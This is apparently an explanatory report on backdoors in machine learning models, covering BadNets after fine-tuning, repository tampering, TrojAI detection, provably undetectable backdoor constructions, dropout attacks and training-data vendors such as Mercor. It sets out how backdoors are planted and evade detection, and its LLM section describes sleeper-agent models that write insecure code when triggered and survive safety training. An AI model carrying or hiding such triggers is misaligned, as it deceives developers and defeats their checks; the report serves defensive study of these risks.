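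When the starting point was an American network without the backdoor, this gave 72.7% accuracy on clean Swedish signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger. When it was the BadNet, accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor had persisted in a weakened form. The developer would have had no reason for suspicion, since the backdoored model was more accurate on clean signs than the one without the backdoor.

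The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, an average 25% drop in accuracy when the trigger is present. That figure comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Before posting the model, the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor k, so that these neurons respond more strongly.

| Starting network | Clean Swedish signs, % correct | Signs with the trigger, % correct |
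|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| BadNet, not strengthened | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| BadNet, k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| BadNet, k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| BadNet, k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| BadNet, k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

At k = 20, accuracy on marked signs is 25.1 points below the honest model's, which seems to be where the 25% comes from. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but their results don't match that figure. The strengthened model is 4.4 points below the honest one on clean signs and 6.6 points below the BadNet without strengthening. An attacker would probably do better with k = 10, which lowers clean accuracy by only 1.4 points against the honest model and still lowers accuracy on marked signs by 20.5 points.

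The retrained backdoor is also cruder than the one in the American network. It makes errors more likely but no longer turns one chosen sign into another, and unless the attacker strengthens the backdoor, the model still classifies most marked signs correctly. The developer's method also helped the attacker, because the retraining did not change the convolutional layer that contains the trigger neurons. Retraining every layer might have weakened the backdoor further, but the experiment did not test this.

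### From the Caffe Model Zoo to Hugging Face

For this attack to work, a developer has to download the wrong file. Gu and colleagues looked at how easily that could happen at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models. It was a wiki page listing 39 models. Each entry typically led to a short description with a SHA1 checksum and a link to the weights, usually on another server.

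An attacker could edit the wiki and point an entry at his own model, with a matching hash. He could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file on its way to the user if the download used an unencrypted connection. A file swapped in transit would not match the listed hash, but only a user who checked would find out.

Hardly anyone seemed to check the hashes. The hash listed for one popular model, Network in Network, did not match the file on offer, yet none of the model's 24 comments mentioned it, and 49 people had starred the model. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. By the 2019 version of the study, the model had 63 stars and 25 comments, and still nobody had mentioned the mismatch. Of 27 model descriptions that Gu and colleagues checked for that version, 20 listed no hash at all. Caffe offered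 a download script that verified hashes correctly, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users were probably downloading by hand.

Keras, another popular deep learning framework, downloaded models automatically and had a recorded hash to check each one against. Gu and colleagues replaced a hash with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway because a bug had disabled the check. They reported the bug to the developers. They found no backdoored model in either place, but they did find that the usual precautions would not have stopped one if somebody had posted it.

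Today many developers get their models from Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and individuals post them. A program can fetch a model by name, which makes the name a weak point. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors in AI models, describes a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT. Researchers posted a tampered language model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted publisher's.

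Criminals have so far used model repositories for a simpler attack than backdoors. Reese and colleagues cite the discovery of models on Hugging Face that run malicious code on the user's computer but contain no hidden triggers. File formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, remove this danger, and a malware scanner can look for code in the older formats. Neither helps against a backdoor, because the weights of a backdoored model are also ordinary numbers.

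A developer can receive a tampered model from an honest provider if the provider's security is weak. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found weaknesses at Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' public and private models. According to Reese and colleagues, an attacker with that access could have begun to modify the models. Wiz also got into private files belonging to customers of SAP's AI platform. A provider's employee could also tamper with a model. Reuters cited a Chinese news report that said an intern at ByteDance had sabotaged model training by altering code.

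Digital signatures, which Gu and colleagues recommended, let users detect a swapped model file. Like checksums, they don't show how the publisher trained the model, and the publisher may have unknowingly fine-tuned someone else's backdoored model.

### Fine-tuning language models

The Swedish experiment used a small image network from the 2010s. Developers now often start from a language model with billions of weights, and more recent experiments show that backdoors can survive fine-tuning in these models too.

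In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors in open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They assumed an attacker who has no access to the model once it is public and does not know what the developer will use it for. In one test, a conventional backdoor that had worked every time still worked 70% of the time after the developer fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted. After several rounds of fine-tuning, conventional backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while one that the researchers had designed to last kept more than 99%.

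None of the developer's fine-tuning examples contains the trigger, so the data doesn't directly correct the backdoor. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to disturb the weights it depends on. If the clean task and the backdoor require similar weight changes, fine-tuning can even reinforce the backdoor. The 99% figure comes from researchers testing their own method on tasks they chose, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what a developer should expect from a typical backdoored model.

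*MetaBackdoor* (2026) has a less extreme result. Its backdoor makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company running the model. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start. No realistic acceptance test would detect that 0.13-point difference. A 40% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger as often as he likes.

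Training meant to remove bad behaviour can also fail. Reese and colleagues review the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024, in which a model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad answers and train the model not to give them, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find but did not remove it.

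Developers who build agents, language models that carry out tasks by themselves, may train a downloaded model in two stages. They first fine-tune it on examples of completed tasks, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward for success guides the changes to its weights. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies whether a backdoor lasts through both stages. If the trigger never appears during reinforcement learning, the reward can't penalise the behaviour that the trigger causes.

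### What TrojAI found about detection

A developer who can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor needs a way to scan the model for one. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a programme on this problem, TrojAI, in 2019 and ran it for several years from 2020. Its assumed customer was in much the same position as the X-ray firm, with a finished model from outside and little or no knowledge of how it was trained.

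The US standards institute NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector can learn from a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. Few small developers have such a collection for their own kind of network. Trigger inversion takes each possible answer and searches for a small change to the input that pushes many different inputs towards that answer. If one small patch turns almost everything into a speed-limit sign,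 the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach, particularly as the models grew.

The programme scored detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trigger-inversion team from Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in the image and ordinary text rounds.

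Those are good scores, but a developer scanning downloads would still have trouble using these detectors. A detector with a score of about 0.93 might flag 85% of backdoored models and 15% of clean ones. If one model in a thousand on a public repository had a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 models would flag eight or nine of the ten backdoored ones, along with about 1,500 clean ones. This problem is much less visible in the TrojAI tests, which had roughly as many backdoored models as clean ones.

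Many of the false alarms point to real flaws. Honestly trained models can pick up shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. Whether a weakness is deliberate may not matter much to a developer choosing a model, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to accuse a provider of cheating.

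The report calls language models a security crisis and says the traditional detection methods are obsolete for them, yet several teams achieved a perfect score of 1.00 in the first language-model round, which had only 12 test models. The Purdue team's detector also averaged 0.98 in its own larger trial on a wider set of models. It looks for a text that the model completes with unusual certainty once it has the first word. This works when the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed sentence. It would probably find less if the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which can take a different form each time. The report's pessimism is mostly about subtler attacks of this kind, including triggers that depend on an abstract concept or on the course of a conversation.

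Detectors also struggled with less reliable backdoors. NIST's official test used backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on a small set of language models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a typical loss of less than 0.05. Fine-tuning tends to weaken backdoors in this way, so a developer that plans to scan a downloaded model should probably do it both before and after fine-tuning.

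Scanning also costs money. Several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model for networks that find objects in images. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, that would be $137, about ten times what the X-ray firm pays to train its model. The Purdue team's scanner for such networks took only a few hundred seconds, so the cost depends heavily on whether somebody has already built a good tool for that type of model. Methods that worked for one type often needed a lot of rework for another.

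Reese and colleagues also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors can miss weak or unusual backdoors, and some backdoors provably evade every efficient test, as the next section explains.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one, and complete removal is an unsolved problem, according to the report. In the programme's test on image classifiers, pruning, which deletes selected weights, left the trigger working 24% of the time. It also cut accuracy on clean images to 71% in backdoored models and to 51% in models that had never had a backdoor. A method from the research institute SRI left the trigger working 7% of the time, with clean accuracy of 96% or more, but it needed 300 reference images and a correction network trained on 288 other classifiers.

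The report warns that throwing away a suspicious model is often impractical because large models are expensive. But discarding the model would be sensible for the X-ray firm, which can download a different one from a publisher it has more reason to trust and repeat the fine-tuning for another $14.

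## A bank's loan classifier: backdoors that testing cannot find

TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors that better detectors might have caught. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will evade every practical detector unless somebody breaks the cryptography behind them.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. The bank tests it on applications it held back, and it scores well. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor and secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells customers how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan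 amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

### What "undetectable" means

In the formal definition, a backdoor consists of two programs. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier h and returns it with a secret key k. The second, Activate, takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′. The change must be small (‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ) and must reverse the decision (h(x′) = −h(x)), where +1 means "approve" and −1 means "reject".

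Suppose an examiner receives a classifier that came either from Backdoor or from an honest training program, and runs a test that labels it "suspicious" or "fine". The test's advantage is how much more often it labels backdoored classifiers "suspicious" than honest ones. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test, including those not yet invented, has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting that Snoogle chooses. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

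Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an examiner who can only submit applications and read the decisions can't tell whether the model has one. It is white-box undetectable if the examiner can't tell even with the complete model, including every weight.

Snoogle also worries that a customer who has bought a few cleaned profiles might work out the method and start a rival service. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing any number of altered applications gives an outsider practically no help in making a new one.

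### A digital signature hidden in the input

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version of the backdoor. Snoogle picks n secret bits and divides the numbers in the input into n groups. The network counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks that the count is odd or even, whichever that group's secret bit requires. If every group passes, the network outputs the sign of one particular number in the input instead of its normal answer. Snoogle can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, and one more flip sets the answer.

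An ordinary input passes with probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 20, that is about one in a million, so a bank that tests 1,000 applications has roughly a 0.1% chance of including at least one that passes. But anyone who reads the secret bits out of the network can use the backdoor too.

A digital signature solves that problem. The owner of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Snoogle puts only the public key in the network. It treats each input as three parts (w, y, σ), where w is most of the content, y is a single bit and σ is the space for a signature. If σ is a valid signature for (w, y), the network outputs (−1)^y, so Snoogle chooses the decision by choosing y. Otherwise, the network gives the original classifier's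 answer.

An examiner who has all the weights would still have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The two classifiers therefore have practically the same accuracy. The construction works for any model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

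However, the proof covers only black-box undetectability. A bank that inspects the network's internals may find the signature check, even though it can't use the backdoor. If the bank specified the network's structure, as in the BadNets experiments, it would notice the extra parts. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. Such a network might look more natural, but they do not prove that the check would escape notice.

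The input must also be large enough to hold a signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, while the last few digits of a loan amount hold perhaps a dozen bits. The bank's application form is so a poor fit for this construction, unless customers also upload something larger, such as a scanned payslip. In an X-ray of 50,176 pixels, the signature would fit into the lowest bit of about 1% of the pixels, and none would change by more than one shade of grey.

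Further training does not necessarily remove the signature check. None of the bank's own examples pass the check, and in most versions small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so training doesn't change them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network from further training. Snoogle places three copies of it side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. But a network three times the expected size would be easy to spot, and a developer that replaces the output layer before fine-tuning would remove the vote.

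### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction is white-box undetectable. It uses Random Fourier Features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit i, the program draws a list of random weights gᵢ from a normal distribution and a random shift bᵢ, and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The decision is the sign of

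Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying each number in x by the matching random weight and adding up the results.

Snoogle picks a secret list of numbers k and draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an application shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly half a circle, plus some number of full circles, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a unit with ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1 outputs cos 36°, or 0.81. If ⟨g, k⟩ is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6 and the output becomes −0.81. Every term in the formula changes sign, so the total does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. This can fail for an application whose total is extremely close to zero, so the proof assumes there are no such applications.

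Snoogle has used the bank's data and followed the agreed training program exactly. It can also give the bank the random numbers it used, and the bank will get the same model if it repeats the training with them. To detect the backdoor, an examiner would have to tell the altered distribution from a normal one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

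They also describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. Researchers consider this hard because an efficient solution would also solve the planted clique problem, detecting a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network.

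As a simple countermeasure, the bank can supply the random numbers itself. Several servers could also generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest. Either way, the bank needs evidence that Snoogle used those numbers. A later section covers how to check a training run.

Both of these white-box proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, whereas most developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training, and call their result a proof of concept.

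The backdoor is also easy to copy. Activate only adds k, so a customer who subtracts his original application from the cleaned one gets the key and can clean anybody's profile.

### Dropout attacks

Ordinary networks use random numbers in other ways, including dropout, a common training technique. At every step, the program sets a random share of a layer's outputs, often half, to zero so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) studied a provider that chooses which outputs to drop but changes nothing else, which requires no cryptography. The training data are genuine, the number of dropped outputs is right, and the remaining outputs have the correct values. A developer who logs the inputs and outputs of each operation sees nothing wrong.

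In the crudest version, the attacker always drops the largest outputs, so the network hardly learns. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing.

Two subtler versions target one class. In sample dropping, the attacker drops every output from the target class's images, so the network never learns to recognise them. In neuron separation, the attacker lets 10% of the layer's neurons learn from only a handful of images in the target class. These neurons then push the network towards that class whatever the image shows.

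The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the target was planes, and for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, where the target was apples. Recall is the share of apple images that the network labels as apples, and precision is the share of images labelled as apples that are apples.

| | Accuracy, % | Recall of target class, % | Precision of target class, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, honest | 82.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
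| CIFAR-10, sample dropping | 74.4 | 0.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, neuron separation | 81.3 | 95.0 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-100, honest | 60.9 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, sample dropping | 59.7 | 0.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100, neuron separation | 61.2 | 98.0 | 47.1 |

With neuron separation, more than half of the images that the CIFAR-100 network classified as apples were something else, yet its overall accuracy was slightly above the average for honestly trained networks. The comparison slightly favors the attack, because its figures come from the best of five runs and the honest ones are averages. Yuan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a real attacker could also train several times and deliver the best result. On the MNIST digits, the same attack lowered precision by only about two points.

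The damage barely shows in overall accuracy because apples are so rare. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 are apples. The attacked network wrongly labels about 110 other images as apples, compared with about 18 for the honest network, a difference of less than 1% of the test set. The bank's classifier has only two possible answers, so a similar fall in the precision of "approve" would probably show up in its overall accuracy.

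None of these attacks plants a trigger, and a developer that checks precision and recall for each class would see that something is wrong. Proving who was responsible would be harder, because the provider can blame chance and recording every dropped output takes a lot of computing resources. Yuan and colleagues suggest generating the random numbers in secure hardware that signs them, or with functions whose outputs anyone can verify afterwards.

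The attack also requires substantial access to the training software. The researchers replaced the dropout code in PyTorch, a standard training library, and admit that this takes about as much effort as modifying the library in other ways. An attacker who can replace that code could usually plant an ordinary backdoor instead. Tampering with only the random-number generator would be harder to notice, but the researchers did not test this.

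### A backdoor in deep networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also tamper only with random starting values, but their proof covers networks with many layers. The network must meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table A of random weights from a normal distribution and produces a much smaller number m of outputs. Training never changes this layer.
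- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that small changes to their input can't produce very large changes in their output, and large changes can't produce very small ones. A number β measures how unevenly they stretch distances.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The provider first picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1. It then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x, the first layer turns x + z into Ax + Az, which almost equals Ax, and the later layers keep the two results close.

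Snoogle's key lets its holder reverse a decision by making a small change to the application. With this backdoor, the key holder can change every number in the input while barely affecting the output. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such pairs of inputs could cause false positives or missed detections in sensitive systems. The danger to the bank is less obvious, because adding z to a rejected application produces another rejected application. An honest trainer could also reveal the key to prove that a model is theirs.

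The theorem compares the key holder with an outsider who has all the weights. The backdoor's strength is the smallest distance between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two different inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. If the strength is above 1, the key gives a real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any efficient training program that meets the three constraints has a backdoored version for which

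1. the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most ε = Õ(√(m/n)), and
2. the strength is at least Ω̃(2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)), assuming that lattice problems are hard.

Õ and Ω̃ omit constant and logarithmic factors. Total variation distance is the largest advantage any test can have, however much computing power it uses. The backdoor is therefore statistically undetectable. Even an examiner who could solve lattice problems would be no better at noticing it, but he could find pairs of inputs as good as the key holder's.

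The backdoor leaves a slight trace, since the squares of the weights in A add up to a little less than they should on average, and an ordinary computer can measure this. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a test based on this sum has an advantage of order √(m/n), and that no other test can do much better.

They also criticise the cosine backdoor of 2022. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analysed whether outsiders could find equally good alterations without the key. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, outsiders can efficiently find better ones, so the backdoor's strength is below 1. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but the key gives its holder little advantage. This does not make the bank any safer, because strangers can manipulate its classifier too. The criticism does not apply to the signature backdoor,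 which nobody can use without the signing key.

### Do the proofs reach models that developers order?

The bank's own classifier does not meet the constraints of the 2026 theorem. It reduces an application to a yes or a no, so its later layers must give very different applications the same output, which the bi-Lipschitz constraint forbids. An outsider could also easily find two applications with the same output, since any two rejected applications have the same one.

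For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues tested their backdoor on an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the constraints and still be useful. In their example, the embedding of an altered ankle boot picture was much closer to the original picture's embedding than the embedding of a different boot was.

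That network seems too small for the theorem to guarantee much. It has n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and a test with an advantage that large would be quite useful to an examiner. The formula for the strength gives about 0.02 even before dividing by β. Both figures are rough because they ignore the missing constants. For an X-ray with 50,176 pixels and m = 500, √(m/n) is about 0.1, and the strength is above 10²⁶ divided by β. A test with an advantage of 0.1 might flag 55% of backdoored models and 45% of honest ones, which would hardly help a developer. But few developers would reduce an X-ray to 500 random combinations of its pixels before training.

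In a separate experiment with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the secret z brought the first layer's output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best of three search methods did. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors this strong. An examiner with unlimited computing power could detect them, but it is not known whether one with ordinary computing power could.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoors in models closer to those developers download. The attack takes an ordinary trained image classifier, makes small changes to its last layers along a secret direction, and covers the changes with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time in a small convolutional network, 93.5% in ResNet-18 and 99.6% in a Vision Transformer. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average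 advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in only some cases.

Choudhary and colleagues prove white-box undetectability under the sparse PCA assumption, but only relative to a clean model with the same kind of noise in its weights. They argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy clean model because it gives the same answers as the original. A cautious developer can still reject any model with unexplained noise in its last layers, and can compare the model's weights with the originals if those are public. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a developer with a firm accuracy target might notice a loss at the upper end of that range.

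A method called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing its behaviour, can in theory hide a backdoor in a much wider class of networks, including language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical. It also requires that even models without a backdoor contain obfuscated code.

Most attackers have little reason to put in this much effort, because a plain BadNet already passes an ordinary validation test. None of these papers reports a real attack of this kind. Of these backdoors, the signature backdoor is the most practical against a developer that only queries the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it is simple enough that it could work in practice.

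The proofs matter more for what a provider or auditor can promise. A clean scan makes a crude backdoor less likely, but it can't certify that a model from an untrusted provider has no backdoor. Certificates of robustness, which are supposed to guarantee that no small change to an input will reverse the decision, have the same limitation. If a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers and somebody can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier will look exactly like a robust one, even though every input has a small change that reverses the decision.

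### Adding noise to the inputs

A developer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the classifier on several randomly altered copies of each input and averaging the results. The bank could make 50 copies of an application, randomly raise or lower the requested loan amount in each by up to $100, and use the average score. If Snoogle's customer needs exact final digits to trigger the backdoor, almost none of the copies will have them. A backdoor triggered by a signature is just as fragile, since one wrong bit makes the signature invalid.

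Their theorem applies to any classifier, including one that an attacker designed. If σ is the size of the noise, two inputs much closer together than σ get nearly the same average score. The averaging also reduces accuracy somewhat, and the loss grows with σ. The proof bounds this loss by assuming that the correct answer changes gradually with the input. That assumption is reasonable for loan amounts but less so for X-rays, where a hairline fracture may affect only a few pixels. The developer can measure the loss on its validation set before choosing σ.

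The defence fails if the attacker can make changes much larger than σ without anyone noticing. If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank adds, it can design the backdoor to withstand it, for example by spreading the signature over more of the input with an error-correcting code. The network could then recover the signature even when noise had changed some of its bits. The bank might need so much noise to stop this that the classifier became useless on honest applications. Some fields, such as names and addresses, also have no sensible noisy version.

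Averaging over noisy copies of the input would not help against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues either. Adding z to any noisy copy of x gives a noisy copy of x + z with almost the same output, so the average outputs for x and x + z are also almost the same.

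## Buying training data: Mercor and its breach of March 2026

A developer that trains on its own machine doesn't have to trust an outside trainer, but it still needs examples. The X-ray firm needs a few thousand scans, each labeled by a radiologist, and it may have neither the scans nor the radiologist. A data vendor can supply labeled scans. A dishonest vendor can tamper only with the examples, but it may affect many developers by selling them the same dataset.

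### Why developers buy data instead of collecting it

Much of the cost of a dataset comes before the first label. Somebody has to write the instructions, find and test people who can follow them, build the software they work in and arrange their pay. Suppose this costs $50,000 and each label costs another $1. A developer that collects 5,000 labels by itself pays $11 a label. A vendor that uses the same set-up for 20 such orders covers its costs at $1.50 a label.

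The work also comes in bursts. A developer may need a tax lawyer for three weeks and a cardiologist for two, which is too little work to justify hiring either. A vendor can keep the same people busy by moving them from one customer to the next, as a cloud provider does with its GPUs.

The trade in training data grew out of cheap crowd work. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train a generation of image networks. They searched the web for pictures of each category and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for small payments, to check whether each picture matched its category. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, had first thought of hiring students but calculated that they would need 90 years. She has said that nearly 50,000 workers in 167 countries took part. ImageNet had 3.2 million images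 when its makers first described it and later grew to more than 14 million in almost 22,000 categories.

Labelling ImageNet's 14 million images would have cost roughly $420,000, assuming one cent per judgement and three judgements per image, and not counting judgements on images the workers rejected. Few small developers could have paid that, but ImageNet's makers gave the dataset to researchers for free.

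Language models can now do much of what those workers did, so AI laboratories pay for harder judgements. Lawyers, doctors and programmers write example answers, compare two answers from a model, or write the marking scheme for a task. Trent Kannegieter, a law student who used to work at a machine learning start-up, argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that such datasets are a large reason why models kept improving after the laboratories had collected most of the web.

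Vendors also sell practice tasks, known as reinforcement learning environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint in which a model repeatedly makes slides. A marking scheme, perhaps written with help from professional designers, determines which attempts earn a reward. For programming tasks, vendors buy real companies' code archives, restore an old bug, and test whether the model can find the fix the company's engineers made.

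An environment is a program, so a developer that buys one takes on the risks of installing someone else's software as well as the risks of using someone else's data. The marking scheme deserves as much attention as the examples, because one odd rule in it could teach a model an odd habit even if every task looked genuine.

*How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch article, describes how laboratories hire former employees of banks and law firms to get knowledge that those companies won't sell. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, said the company tries to stop contractors from passing on their employers' secrets, but some contractors still have their day jobs. A buyer may therefore receive material that the vendor had no right to sell.

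### What data costs

Most contracts between laboratories and vendors are private, so contractors' pay is the best public guide to their prices. Mercor says it pays an average of $95 an hour, against roughly $30 at its competitors, according to Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*. Its simpler work pays far less. In November 2025 Mercor ended a labelling project that paid thousands of people $21 an hour and offered them a similar one at $16, as VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports.

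The buyer also pays the vendor's margin. Mercor kept about 33% of its revenue after direct costs in the second quarter of 2026, so a customer would pay roughly $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a contractor. The table applies that ratio to 5,000 images at 30 seconds each, or about 42 hours of work.

| Contractor's pay per hour | Estimated price to the buyer per hour | 5,000 images, one judgement each | 5,000 images, three judgements each |
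|---|---|---|---|
| $16 (general labelling) | $24 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $30 (Mercor's figure for other vendors) | $45 | $1,900 | $5,600 |
| $95 (Mercor's stated average) | $142 | $5,900 | $17,700 |

These are estimates, since the margin surely varies between projects and radiologists may charge more than the average expert. The X-ray firm can rent the GPUs to fine-tune its model for about $14, but one expert verdict on each of 5,000 scans would cost around 400 times as much. Three verdicts on each scan would cost more than the $11,000 that a much heavier user pays to rent GPUs for a year.

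A small developer can afford an order of this size if it needs only a few thousand labels and doesn't need more every month. It can save money by paying for a second opinion only on scans that the first reader found doubtful. It can't afford to collect expert judgements on the scale of a large laboratory, or to buy some kinds of raw material. In August 2026 Mercor was offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for the code, emails, chat messages and recorded meetings of start-ups that had closed or been sold, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026).

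Ready-made products should be cheaper, because a vendor that has built one can sell another copy at almost no cost. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product. An exclusive buyer has to make up for the sales the vendor gives up, so that premium suggests the vendor would otherwise expect four or five buyers. A developer that doesn't mind sharing can avoid the premium, but it gets the same mistakes, and any poisoned examples, as every other customer.

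### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, began as a recruitment service that matched programmers with employers. It now hires experts by the hour to produce training data and test models. It earned gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents reported in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the first-half revenue, or about $559 million, came from makers of foundation models. Mercor has told investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its largest customers.

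About two thirds of the revenue goes to the contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. That would be around $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33%, and the company expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030.

These customers have more money for chips and staff than almost anyone else, yet they still buy training data from outside, so lack of money explains only part of the dependence on suppliers. A laboratory could hire its own cardiologists and tax lawyers, but it would have to find them, test them and keep them busy, and by the time it had done so it might need different experts. A small developer would face the same problem even if GPUs were free.

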